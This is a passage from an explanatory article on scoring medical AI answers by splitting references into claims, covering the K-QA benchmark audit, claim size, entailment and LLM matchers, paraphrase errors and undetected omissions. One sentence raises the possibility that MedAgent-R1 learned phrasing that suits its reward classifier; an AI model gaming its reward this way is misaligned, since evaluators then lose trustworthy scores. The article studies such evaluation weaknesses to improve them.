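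Stinard, an emergency physician who also built the benchmark and the system it tested, audited 120 of the questions. Each question appeared twice, with answers from two different setups, and one review was repeated, so the 44% is a share of 241 records, not 241 different references. Stinard rated another 29.5% of the records outright wrong and 19.5% as needing revision. Questions about negated findings ("no chest pain") make up more than a quarter of the benchmark but only 4% of the audit. Weighting each category by its share of the full benchmark changes the 44% to 46%, so the mix of questions made little difference.

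Two outside physicians reviewed 100 items and found 61% to 64% of the references defective. They were harsher than Stinard, whose dual role might suggest a biased audit.

Many of the errors followed patterns. The software treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, although clinicians use the phrase for a chronic one. It confused drugs that patients received in hospital with those prescribed at discharge. None of the audited references about changes between admissions was fully correct. In a separate check, Stinard found eight cases in which the software had attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

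These errors distorted the scores. Stinard judged 59% of the answers correct where the reference was faulty, and 46% where it was right. The keyword scorer rejected 97 of 240 answers that Stinard accepted, and faulty references caused 63% of those rejections. They distorted the comparison between the two setups less, hiding part of the real difference but not reversing it. By Stinard's judgement, the stronger setup led by 35 percentage points overall and by 41 points where the reference was correct.

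That is reassuring only if the errors affect all models equally. A model that makes the same mistake as the software, such as reading "history of" as "resolved", would score higher against the faulty reference, and a more accurate model would score lower.

K-QA used GPT-4 only to split physicians' text into claims. This is much safer than having a model write the text, because the physicians had already decided what was true. An evaluator who wants to save experts' time should therefore automate the splitting before automating the writing.

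### What makes a good claim

K-QA's guidelines for physicians ask for statements that are concise, accurate, definitive and self-contained, and that don't overlap. They then give rules for common problems:

- Lists. If each item matters by itself, it gets its own statement. For a traveller to Brazil, yellow fever vaccination and typhoid vaccination are two statements. If the items are only suggestions, such as ideas for a weekly menu, they stay together as one nice-to-have statement.
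- Alternatives. ACE inhibitors and ARBs are two types of blood-pressure drug that patients should not take together. The statement must therefore be "either ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both". With two separate statements, a model that recommended both drugs would get full marks for dangerous advice.
- Conditions. "If lifestyle changes alone don't lower blood pressure, medication may be necessary" stays whole. Splitting it could produce the claim that medication is needed, which the physician did not say.
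- Drug names. A statement gives both the generic name and the brand name. This would help a matcher that doesn't know they are the same drug.

The guidelines also warn against needless detail. "Since you are traveling to Brazil next month" includes a date that is irrelevant to which vaccines the traveller needs. A matcher could mark the claim unsupported because the model's answer doesn't mention the date.

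An extractor needs similar rules in its prompt. Manes and colleagues told GPT-4 to list self-contained, concise claims that together include all the information in the answer. They added three worked examples and rules for lists, alternatives and conditions. But the prompt contradicts itself. One rule calls for separate claims when two treatments are mutually exclusive, while the sample format for the same case keeps them in one claim, as the physicians' guidelines require.

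The worked examples have faults too. Two claims about a hepatitis test begin with "These antibodies", so a reader can't tell which antibodies these are without seeing the rest of the list. In another example, the physician advises a woman with abdominal pain to seek help if it doesn't go away or gets worse, but the example's list of claims leaves out both warning signs. Physicians checked GPT-4's output for K-QA and could fix such faults, but nobody would fix them in a fully automatic system.

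Answers to patients also contain many sentences that state no fact, such as expressions of sympathy ("I'm sorry you're in pain") or courtesy ("I hope this helps"). If the extractor turns these into claims, the reference won't support them, and the answer's precision score will fall.

### How a split can lose a condition

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) write in *MedScore*, a paper on checking the facts in medical answers, that LLMs' mistakes are especially apparent when they evaluate answers by splitting them into claims. The conditions attached to a piece of advice are easy to lose because they are often in a separate clause.

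The following invented example shows the effect on the score. A physician writes, "Doctors usually start with metformin for type 2 diabetes if kidney function is normal, and they raise the dose gradually." A good split gives two claims:

- If kidney function is normal, doctors usually start with metformin for type 2 diabetes.
- Doctors raise the dose of metformin gradually.

A bad split gives three:

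- Doctors usually start with metformin for type 2 diabetes.
- The patient's kidney function is normal.
- Doctors raise the dose of metformin gradually.

Of two model answers, the careless one recommends metformin at a gradually increasing dose and never mentions the kidneys, while the careful one repeats the physician's advice in full. The matcher in this example is strict, so it doesn't count advice for everyone as support for the conditional claim, or conditional advice as support for the claim about everyone.

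| Answer | Coverage with the good split | Coverage with the bad split |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Careful | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.00 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

The bad split reverses the ranking. Neither answer can support the claim that the patient's kidney function is normal, because the physician never said so. The careful answer also loses credit for the first claim because it states the condition. A more lenient matcher would credit it, but the two answers would then tie at 0.67.

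The same mistake in the answer list lowers precision. If the extractor drops "if kidney function is normal" from the careful answer, the remaining claim is that doctors usually start everyone on metformin. A physician's reference doesn't support that, so the model appears to have given reckless advice.

### How well models split medical text

The most detailed evidence comes from *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), which used four models to split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into single facts. The prompt, adapted from Min and colleagues' FActScore prompt, included two examples of clinical notes split into facts.

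Splitting a note involves no reference answer, so Munnangi and colleagues compared each list of facts with the note it came from. "Fact precision" is the share of the extracted facts that the note supports. "Fact recall" is the share of the note's sentences that follow from the extracted facts. GPT-4o made these judgements, and clinical experts also labelled a sample of 1,036. GPT-4o found 96% of the cases that the experts labelled as supported, and the experts agreed with 86% of the cases that it labelled as supported. The table gives the results for notes on medical procedures.

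| Extractor | Facts per sentence | Fact precision | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 98.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-mini | 1.45 | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.12 | 95.9% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 84.2% | 49.4% |

All four extractors left out more facts than they invented. The number of facts they produced per sentence differed most on discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay. From the same summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced 0.60.

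Clinical experts also reviewed splits of 20 notes. They judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, 88% able to stand alone, and 88% atomic, meaning that the fact couldn't usefully be divided further. They judged only 45% of Llama 3 8B's facts correct. Just one of the 20 splits captured everything in its note. Some long notes were split into more than 200 facts that still left information out.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Hospital notes are also harder to split into claims than an answer to a patient, because they are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments, and the research copies have often lost their headings and tables. A single finding can combine several facts, as in Munnangi and colleagues' example of an irregularity on a chest scan that is the remains of a slowly healing bruise. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the error rate on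 an 89-word answer. Still, these models omitted more claims than they invented, and any extractor is worth checking for the same pattern.

A claim missing from the reference list goes untested, so no model can gain or lose by it, but leaving a claim out of the answer list can hide an error. In the warfarin example, answer A claimed that taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk. If the extractor missed that claim, A's precision would rise from 3 ÷ 6 to 3 ÷ 5.

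Such omissions leave coverage unchanged only if the matcher reads the whole answer, as it does in K-QA. *FIRE-Bench* splits both texts into claims and compares the two lists. If the extractor missed A's correct claim about acetaminophen, a list-to-list comparison would count the physician's claim as missing, and A's coverage would fall from 0.60 to 0.40.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 with the same prompt to split both the reference and the answer into claims. They checked the automatic evaluation against human judgement on a third of the reference instances and report a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.89. Recall is again lower than precision, which fits the evidence from hospital notes. But they present the check as a test of the automatic protocol, which includes matching as well as splitting, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of claim extraction alone.

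### How claim size changes the score

Claims can be too coarse or too fine. One *FIRE-Bench* task is to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published finding is that accuracy follows a U shape, highest when the information is at the start or the end and lowest when it is in the middle. An extractor could list this as one claim or as three. An agent that discovers only the drop in the middle would score 0 out of 1 in the first case and 1 out of 3 in the second.

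Coarse claims give lower scores because a model has to get every detail right to earn any credit. If a model covers each detail with probability *q*, independently of the others, it covers a claim with *k* details with probability *q*<sup>k</sup>. For a model that covers 80% of the details:

| Details per claim | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |

Real details are not independent. A model that gets one fact about a drug right will probably get the next one right too, so the actual drop would be smaller. Giving half credit for partial support, as some TREC scores do, would reduce it further. Even so, coverage figures from two tests with different claim sizes are not comparable.

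Claim size can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a reference covers four topics with two details each. One answer gives a single detail on every topic, and another gives both details on two topics and ignores the rest. If each detail is a claim, both answers score 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50. If each topic is one claim that requires both details, the first answer scores 0 and the second still scores 0.50.

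Uneven splitting gives more weight to whatever the extractor divides most finely. A worked example in K-QA's extraction prompt concerns drugs for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, during pregnancy. The list has nine claims: two about drugs to avoid, three about groups of low-risk drugs, and one for each of four biological drugs that doctors generally avoid because their safety is not well established. These four drugs come from one sentence and are avoided for the same reason, but they make up 44% of the list. They would make up 17% if the extractor had put them in one claim. An answer that covered everything except these four drugs would score 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56 with the original list and 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 with the merged one.

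A count of contradictions is even more sensitive to the length of the list. If a model wrote that these biological drugs are well established as safe in pregnancy, that sentence would contradict four claims in the longer list and one in the shorter. K-QA reports contradictions per 100 questions, so on a test of 201 questions the same error would add 2.0 to the result with the longer list and 0.5 with the shorter one.

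Must-have labels increase each claim's effect on the score. K-QA has an average of 4.4 must-have statements per answer, so splitting one in two can noticeably change the score for that question. An answer that misses one of four must-have statements scores 0.75. If the physicians had split the missed statement in two, the same answer would score 0.60.

Munnangi and colleagues measured a related effect on real notes. Their plain fact recall counts every sentence equally. A second version weights each sentence by the estimated number of facts in it and ignores fragments, such as a stray number or unit. This change raised GPT-4o's recall on procedure notes from 78.7% to 92.4%, with the same notes and the same extracted facts. It also reversed the order of the top two extractors on F1, although they were less than half a point apart under both versions. The weighted recall may be too high, because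 the weights are estimated from facts that models extracted, and a sentence the models missed could therefore receive little weight.

No claim size is correct for every purpose, so the practical safeguard is to divide text into claims consistently. For coverage, evaluators can fix the reference list before testing any model and publish it with the scores. Consistency is harder to achieve for precision, because each answer needs a new list. Using one extractor and one prompt for all models helps, but the extractor may still divide one model's bullet points more finely than another's long sentences. The number of claims per answer is worth reporting because it would show when that might have happened, and because very short answers can get perfect precision.

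## Deciding whether a claim is supported, and why paraphrase causes errors

Once the reference claims are fixed, the score depends on whether the matcher decides that the model's answer supports each one. The matcher can reject a claim that the answer expresses in different words, which is a false miss and lowers coverage. It can also accept a claim because the answer uses similar words with a different meaning, which is a false match and raises coverage.

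The two can cancel out in an average, but together they make good and bad models look more alike. Suppose a model's true coverage is *c*, and the matcher rejects a share *m* of the supported claims and accepts a share *f* of the unsupported ones. Then:

measured coverage = *c* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*) × *f*

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) reports that GPT-4, when judging short answers, rejected 11% of those that people considered correct and accepted 13% of those they considered incorrect. At those rates, a model with a true coverage of 0.90 would score 0.81 and one with 0.30 would score 0.36, so a gap of 60 points would shrink to 46. Newer matchers probably make fewer errors, but any matcher that makes both kinds of mistake narrows the gap.

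### Two kinds of matcher

An entailment classifier is a small language model, often with a few hundred million parameters, trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. It works in three steps:

1. The evaluator gives it a text and a claim.
2. It outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: that the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
3. The evaluator compares the probability of support with a threshold and counts the claim as supported if the probability is high enough.

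Suppose the five reference claims about ibuprofen and warfarin get support probabilities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.08. Coverage is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 with a threshold of 0.5, but falls to 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 with a threshold of 0.7.

The best way to choose a threshold is to try several on examples that people have labelled. Chen and colleagues did this with 200 pairs for the classifier they used in training MedAgent-R1, and chose 0.7. At that threshold, the classifier found 84.2% of the unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

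*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured how much the threshold matters. A small model wrote research briefs with citations, and a classifier checked whether each cited source supported its claim. When the model had the right papers and saw the most text from each, 69% of its claims counted as supported at a threshold of 0.3, but only 51% at 0.7. The main finding, that showing the model more of each source improved support, held at every threshold tested. Scores from different thresholds are therefore not comparable, but comparisons made at a single threshold can still be sound.

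The other kind of matcher is a large language model. The evaluator writes a prompt that explains what counts as support, adds the claim and the text to check, and reads the label in the reply. The wording of the prompt affects how strict the matching is, much as a threshold would. For example, Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to ignore minor differences in "phrasing, specificity, or framing", but to reject a pair if one claim was stronger or weaker in a clinically meaningful way, or left out a critical condition. The point at which a difference in specificity stops being minor is left to the model.

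With that prompt, the model answers yes or no and then gives a one-sentence justification. The justification helps reviewers check the verdict, but reasoning can improve the verdict only if the model does it before replying.

Classifiers are cheap to run, work on the evaluator's own computer and don't change unless the evaluator changes them, but they can usually process only a limited amount of text. Chen and colleagues cut each piece of evidence off at 512 tokens (a few hundred words). A large language model can process the whole answer and can match Coumadin with warfarin using its training. That training can also cause false matches, because the model may fill in a fact that isn't in the answer.

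### The whole answer or one claim at a time

A matcher can compare each reference claim with the model's whole answer or with one answer claim at a time. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) split the conclusions of published medical reviews into facts and ask a language model whether an AI agent's full conclusion supports each one. Chen and colleagues instead compare single claims, and count a physician's claim as covered if at least one of the model's claims is equivalent to it.

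Claim-to-claim matching misses content that is spread over two claims. Suppose the reference claim is "People on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen because the combination raises the risk of bleeding." The extractor has split the model's answer into:

- People on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen.
- Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.

Neither answer claim contains the whole reference claim, so a strict matcher rejects both and the reference claim counts as missing. A matcher that checks the reference claim against the full answer would find both parts.

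Requiring equivalence instead of support causes more misses. For example, the answer claim "All anti-inflammatory painkillers, including ibuprofen, raise the bleeding risk for people on warfarin" supports the reference claim that ibuprofen raises this risk, but the two are not equivalent because the answer claim covers more drugs.

Comparing claims one at a time also creates more opportunities for a false match. If the matcher wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs, and its mistakes are independent, a reference claim that is missing from the answer has an 18% chance of matching at least one of 20 answer claims. Comparing five reference claims with 20 answer claims also takes 100 checks, while comparing each reference claim with the whole answer takes five.

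Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, show how much the text around a retrieved sentence can affect a checker's score. They checked summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments against the judgments. For each summary sentence, a program retrieved the most similar sentences in the judgment, and an automatic checker scored how well they supported it. One checker, AlignScore, gave an average score of 0.36 when given each retrieved sentence alone, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side and 0.64 with two. People had written the summaries, so most of the sentences should have had support, and the low scores probably reflect missing context. Scores from two checkers built on entailment classifiers hardly changed, perhaps because these checkers compare sentences in pairs.

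Some stricter matching rules let each item match only once. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read outpatient prescriptions, pairs each drug in the model's list with at most one drug in the true list. A model that merges two drugs into one entry gets partial credit for one and a miss for the other. This is sensible for prescriptions, where merging two drugs is an error, but it would be unfair for prose, where one answer claim can support two reference claims.

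For coverage, checking each reference claim against the whole answer is usually better. Answers to patients are short enough for a language model to read in full, and the result doesn't depend on how an extractor splits them.

### Same meaning in new words, new meaning in the same words

The table gives an invented example of each common change. "Likely error" is the mistake that a weak matcher would tend to make.

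| What changes | Reference claim | Model's answer | Correct verdict | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | People on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen | "Don't take Advil with Coumadin" | Supported | False miss |
| Abbreviation | People with high blood pressure should limit salt | "Limit salt if you have HTN" | Supported | False miss |
| Unit | Fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more suggests diabetes | "126 mg/dL or more suggests diabetes" | Supported | False miss |
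| Specific to general | Take paracetamol for the pain | "Take an over-the-counter painkiller" | Not supported | False match |
| Stated to implied | Do not drive after taking this drug | "It makes most people very drowsy" | Debatable | False miss |
| Negation | Antibiotics do not help a viral sore throat | "Antibiotics help a viral sore throat" | Contradicted | False match |
| Certainty | Statins may cause muscle pain | "Statins cause muscle pain" | Depends on the rule | False match |
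| Number | Take no more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours | "Take no more than 4 g of paracetamol in 12 hours" | Contradicted | False match |

**Synonyms and brand names** caused the error in the warfarin example, where a matcher failed to recognize "acetaminophen" and the answer lost a third of its coverage. *Domain-Relevant Embeddings for Medical Question Similarity* (2019) lists a pair of similar patient questions, one about "hypertension" and the other about "high blood pressure", that two of three models wrongly judged to be different. Replacing synonyms automatically helped only slightly in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, where researchers reworded the correct answers and measured their word overlap with the originals. The average F1 was 0.47. Counting synonyms as matches raised it to 0.49 or 0.50, depending on the dictionary, and also ignoring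 word endings raised it to 0.53 at best. Most of the lost overlap must therefore have come from other kinds of rewording, so a list of drug names can't replace a matcher that compares meaning.

Abbreviations usually cause false misses, but one with two meanings can also cause a false match. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The rest of the answer normally makes the meaning clear, which is another reason to give the matcher the whole answer.

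**Unit conversion.** A matcher will miss correct answers if it can't convert units, and will accept dangerous ones if it ignores units. For example, 50 milligrams of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, is a thousand times as much as 50 micrograms. A program can convert all quantities to one unit before matching starts.

**General and specific statements.** A general statement often supports a more specific one, but not the reverse. If the answer tells people on warfarin to avoid all anti-inflammatory painkillers, it supports the claim that they should avoid ibuprofen. An answer that mentions only ibuprofen doesn't support a reference claim that warns against the whole class, because a patient could follow that answer and still take naproxen. It is sometimes unclear how specific an answer has to be. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician agreed with an LLM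 evaluator of diagnoses in 96.5% of 200 cases. Most of the disagreements were about specificity, such as "possible lung infection or tumor progression" versus "pneumonia".

**Implied content.** Physicians and models differ on whether a source supports a claim that it only implies. Chen and colleagues had physicians and GPT-5.5 judge whether a cited source supported a claim. When the claim was one step of inference away from the source, physicians accepted it 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 accepted it 68% of the time. In one borderline case, the source said that a drug was not recommended if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30. The claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Rejecting this claim is defensible, because a drug could be ruled out below 30 and still need a lower dose at 72. Physicians may accept it because they already know that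 this drug doesn't need a lower dose at that level.

**Negation.** A matcher that relies on similar wording can produce false matches because one small word can reverse a claim. Negation can also cause false misses. For example, "Antibiotics are useless against a viral sore throat" supports the reference claim in the table without containing "not".

**Certainty.** An answer that says statins cause muscle pain entails a reference claim that they may cause it, so a matcher that applies strict entailment will count the reference claim as covered. But the reference claim doesn't support the answer's stronger one. The same overconfident sentence can therefore fully cover the reference claim and still lower the answer's precision. How certain an answer is about a statement can also depend on a later sentence. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, a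 judge model gave too high a score because it credited a tentative line of reasoning that the answer went on to reject. Splitting the answer into claims would make this mistake more likely, because the tentative statement would be listed separately from its rejection.

A wrong number is easy to miss when the rest of the claim is right. In *Evaluation of Faithfulness Using the Longest Supported Subsequence*, Mittal, Schick and colleagues (2023) trained a model to pick out the part of a claim that a source supports. According to one source, Queen Elizabeth II died at 15:10 and her death was announced at 18:30. The claim gave 18:30 as the time of death. People left the time out of the supported part, but the model kept it, and the claim received the maximum score of 1.

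### Tests that reword or corrupt an answer

Examples show that an error can happen, but measuring how often it happens requires a controlled test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing LLM judges, changes an answer in two ways. It paraphrases the answer, which should leave the verdict the same, and it reverses the meaning while keeping the topic and structure, which should flip the verdict. Both tests are needed because a matcher that accepts everything would pass the paraphrase test, and one that rejects everything would never make a false match.

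In the most detailed paraphrase test, Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to keep the facts, then scored the originals and rewrites with six automatic checkers. The table gives average scores for five of the checkers on the 351 legal summaries.

| Checker | Original | Synonyms replaced | Paraphrased | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
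| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Paraphrase alone lowered AlignScore's score by 14 points, more than a quarter of its original value, while MiniCheck's barely changed. Replacing words with synonyms had less effect than full paraphrase, which fits the HIV study's finding that vocabulary explains only part of the problem. The effect also depended on the type of text. On science fiction stories and computer science papers, paraphrase lowered AlignScore's score by no more than 2 points. Mujahid and colleagues didn't test medical text, which, like legal text, relies on exact terms.

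A checker's average score can stay steady while its scores for individual summaries change, because rises and falls cancel out. SummaC-ZS had almost the same average before and after paraphrase. But when Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, it was the second least stable checker on legal text across the seven rewrites.

The "negated" column is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning, for example by replacing "expensive" with "not inexpensive". But in one published example, it reversed the original meaning by writing that certain models "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". A separate classifier judged that 56% of the negated legal sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with 0.4% of the paraphrased ones. Mujahid and colleagues argue that this check can't distinguish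 intended negations from real changes of meaning. Even so, some of the scores that fell to about 0.40 probably should have fallen, because the sentences were false.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, ran the opposite test on medical answers, changing the meaning but keeping most of the wording. OpenAI's o3 wrote the answers, and another model inserted one error into each, such as a wrong dose, a wrong threshold for treatment or unjustified certainty. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The study then graded both versions against the same rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The corrupted answer often got the same score as the original, and in one case a dose a hundred times too high made no real difference to the score.

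Rubric criteria can be broader than reference claims, so these results don't give an error rate for claim matching. A second experiment in the same paper is more informative because it varied how specific the criteria were. It used 490 medical questions, each with one correct answer and one plausible false one. For the hardest false answers, the most specific rubrics gave the correct answer the higher score in about 77% of pairs. When Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts, this share fell to about 47%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. More specific rubrics also reduced the differences between strong and weak grading models. More specific reference claims should help in the same way. A matcher can check a dose directly against "take 75 mg of aspirin a day", but to check it against "take low-dose aspirin", it needs outside information about what counts as a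 low dose.

### Thirty-six clean pairs and 133 real claims

A matcher can do almost perfectly on simple test pairs and still fail on real text, as Baek (2026) found with an entailment classifier in *Component-Level Contributions of Retrieval-Augmented LLM Post-Processing in Streaming Anomaly Detection*. In that study, a language model decided whether each alarm in industrial sensor readings and other data streams was real and explained its decision. The classifier then scored how well the data supported the explanation.

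The scores were so low, between 0.02 and 0.04 on average, that Baek tested whether the classifier could give high scores at all. Baek used 36 hand-written pairs of a text and a claim. The text supported the claim in 12 pairs, contradicted it in 12 and did neither in the other 12. The supported pairs got an average support probability of 0.993, and none scored below 0.98. The other two groups each averaged very close to zero.

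The classifier's most likely label was "neutral" for all 133 claims from real explanations. Three human annotators judged that the data supported 25, 31 and 53 of these claims, and a majority of them accepted 36. All 36 restated measurements from the data instead of drawing conclusions from them, so they should have been among the easier claims to verify. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem, because only five of the 133 claims scored above 0.05.

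The clean pairs ruled out the explanation that the classifier never gives high scores for this kind of text. They didn't test paraphrase, because someone who writes a pair to be clearly supported will choose wording that makes the support clear. Real claims aren't worded for the test, often contain several facts and must be checked against a longer text. Baek's results don't show which of these differences caused the failure. A better test of paraphrase would start with real claims that people have judged to be supported, reword them in several ways and count how many the matcher still accepts.

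### How far matchers agree

Chaganti's study also shows that two matchers can give nearly the same average score while differing on many individual claims. Chaganti ran both the entailment classifier and HHEM, a model built to check whether a text supports a claim, on the same 9,226 claims. The classifier marked 51.2% of them as supported and HHEM marked 52.1%, but their labels matched on only 74.9% of the claims.

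Two matchers that each accept about half of the claims would agree on about half by chance. Agreement of 74.9% is halfway between that and perfect agreement, so Cohen's kappa was 0.50. The averages matched because the disagreements were balanced, with about 1,100 claims accepted only by the classifier and about 1,200 only by HHEM.

This disagreement can have little effect on an average over thousands of claims and still change the score for a single answer substantially. A K-QA answer has 4.4 must-have claims on average, so one changed verdict moves its coverage by about 23 percentage points. If two matchers disagreed as often on K-QA as these did, they would differ on about one must-have claim per answer.

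The choice of matcher also affected one of Chaganti's conclusions. With the classifier, the model's claims were equally well supported whether it had received the right papers or had to rely on a search (58.0% and 58.1%). With HHEM, having the right papers gave an advantage of about 4 points. Showing more text helped with both matchers. Large differences are more likely than ties to remain when the matcher changes, so a close result should be checked with a second matcher before anyone relies on it.

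People also disagree about these decisions. In Jung and colleagues' study, two experts agreed on 83% of verdicts (kappa 0.66) when they decided whether an AI agent's conclusion supported a reference fact. They agreed on only 69% (kappa 0.52) when they checked the agent's facts against a medical review, which was harder because the text was much longer and there was a third label, "contradicted". Some of the disagreement between matchers therefore comes from claims that don't have a clear answer.

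### Leniency, model families and repeated runs

Some disagreement is about strictness rather than meaning. Baek's most lenient annotator accepted every claim that the strictest one did, and 28 more. LLM matchers also differ in strictness, and not always by being more lenient, as GPT-5.5's treatment of implied content shows. A uniformly lenient matcher raises every model's score, which is harmless if the scores are only used to rank models. But the ranking can be wrong if the leniency favours one style of writing. For example, a matcher that accepts "see a doctor if it gets worse" as support for a list of specific warning signs will favour vague answers over precise ones.

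Evaluators also worry that a language model will favour answers from models in its own family. A matcher might recognise its own typical phrasing more easily, which would give related models fewer false misses. Claim matching probably leaves less room for this than an overall grade does, because each verdict concerns one fact and not the quality of the writing. There is little evidence, though. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared AI and human diagnoses for 37 patients and found no sign that the LLM evaluator favoured either. However, at the error rate found in the study's larger check, the evaluator would have made only two or three mistakes in that sample, too few to show a pattern. The study also did not compare model families.

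Training creates a stronger reason to use separate models. Chen and colleagues rewarded MedAgent-R1 for claims that an entailment classifier accepted, so the model could have learned phrasing that suited that classifier. They used GPT-5.5 for the final evaluation to avoid rewarding such phrasing. An evaluator who suspects that a matcher's scores are biased towards some models can rescore the same answers with a matcher from another model family and see whether the gap between models changes.

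Repeated runs can differ because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Chen and colleagues set this randomness to zero and made one call per verdict. They also ran all evaluations for each metric in a single session, since a provider can update a model without notice. That makes results easier to reproduce.

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) describes a way to measure the instability that remains. The method rewords a prompt several times, removes the randomness from the model's replies and calculates the share of replies that give the most common answer. An evaluator could test a matcher this way by rewording each reference claim five times. If the matcher accepts four versions and rejects one, its consistency is 0.8, and the verdict depends partly on how the physician phrased the claim, which running the original wording five times would not reveal.

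## Errors the score does not see: invented content, omissions and padding

Even with sound claim lists and a perfect matcher, some bad answers would score well. Nothing the model adds can lower the coverage score, and it can leave out claims without losing precision. In their basic form, neither score reflects how serious an error is or how the claims fit together.

### An invented dose costs coverage nothing

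In the warfarin example, the physician named paracetamol as the usual alternative to ibuprofen but gave no dose. Suppose a new answer, C, covers all five of the physician's claims and adds, "Take 2 g of paracetamol every four hours." That is 12 g a day, three times the usual adult maximum and enough to cause fatal liver damage.

Answer C still has a coverage of 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00. Its contradiction rate is zero, because the physician wrote nothing about the dose. Only precision changes, from 1.00 to 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83, as it would for a harmless addition.

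Grading rubrics have a similar gap, because people write the criteria before they see the answer. When Farrow and colleagues inserted errors into medical answers, the original and corrupted versions most often tied. On HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, counting each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench.

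The results depended heavily on the type of error. On HealthBench, the original answer won most comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. The criteria often covered wrong treatments and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care, since a clinician can foresee these mistakes. Wrong doses, wrong thresholds and unsupported extra diagnoses are harder to foresee. A list of reference claims should have the same weakness, because it also covers only what its writer thought of.

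Checking the answer's own claims finds more of these errors. Farrow and colleagues took 380 tied pairs, each with an original answer and a version containing an inserted error, split the answers into claims and searched for evidence on each claim. This method listed the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right.

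### Whether longer answers gain

A model can raise its coverage score by listing every possibility. If a patient asks about a headache and the model names twenty causes, the list will probably include the one the physician gave, and the other nineteen don't lower its coverage. They would lower its precision, so checking both scores would expose this tactic.

Asking for a fuller answer doesn't always help, though. Extra length raises coverage only when it includes something the expert had in mind. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from primary care physicians to specialists. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved the overall scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of specialised clinical tools. The researchers suggest this is because the tools' makers had already tuned their instructions.

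### Precision rewards saying little

Answer B on warfarin had perfect precision with its two claims, but it left out the warning signs. Such omissions can be dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' study, individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, but it would have made no claims that could lower its precision.

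The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of its task.

Asking a language model whether anything is missing is a poor substitute for measuring coverage. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether eight designs of LLM judge scored the flawed note lower. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

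Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped detect omissions. One version, which checked the facts separately, detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. New wording, voting among judges and automatic prompt optimisation didn't produce usable detection.

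Coverage works the same way, but starts with a list compiled by an expert instead of a model. This should make it more sensitive than either of these methods, although Fox and colleagues didn't test that. Their results are a good reason to give a grading model the reference claims one by one instead of asking it how complete the answer is overall.

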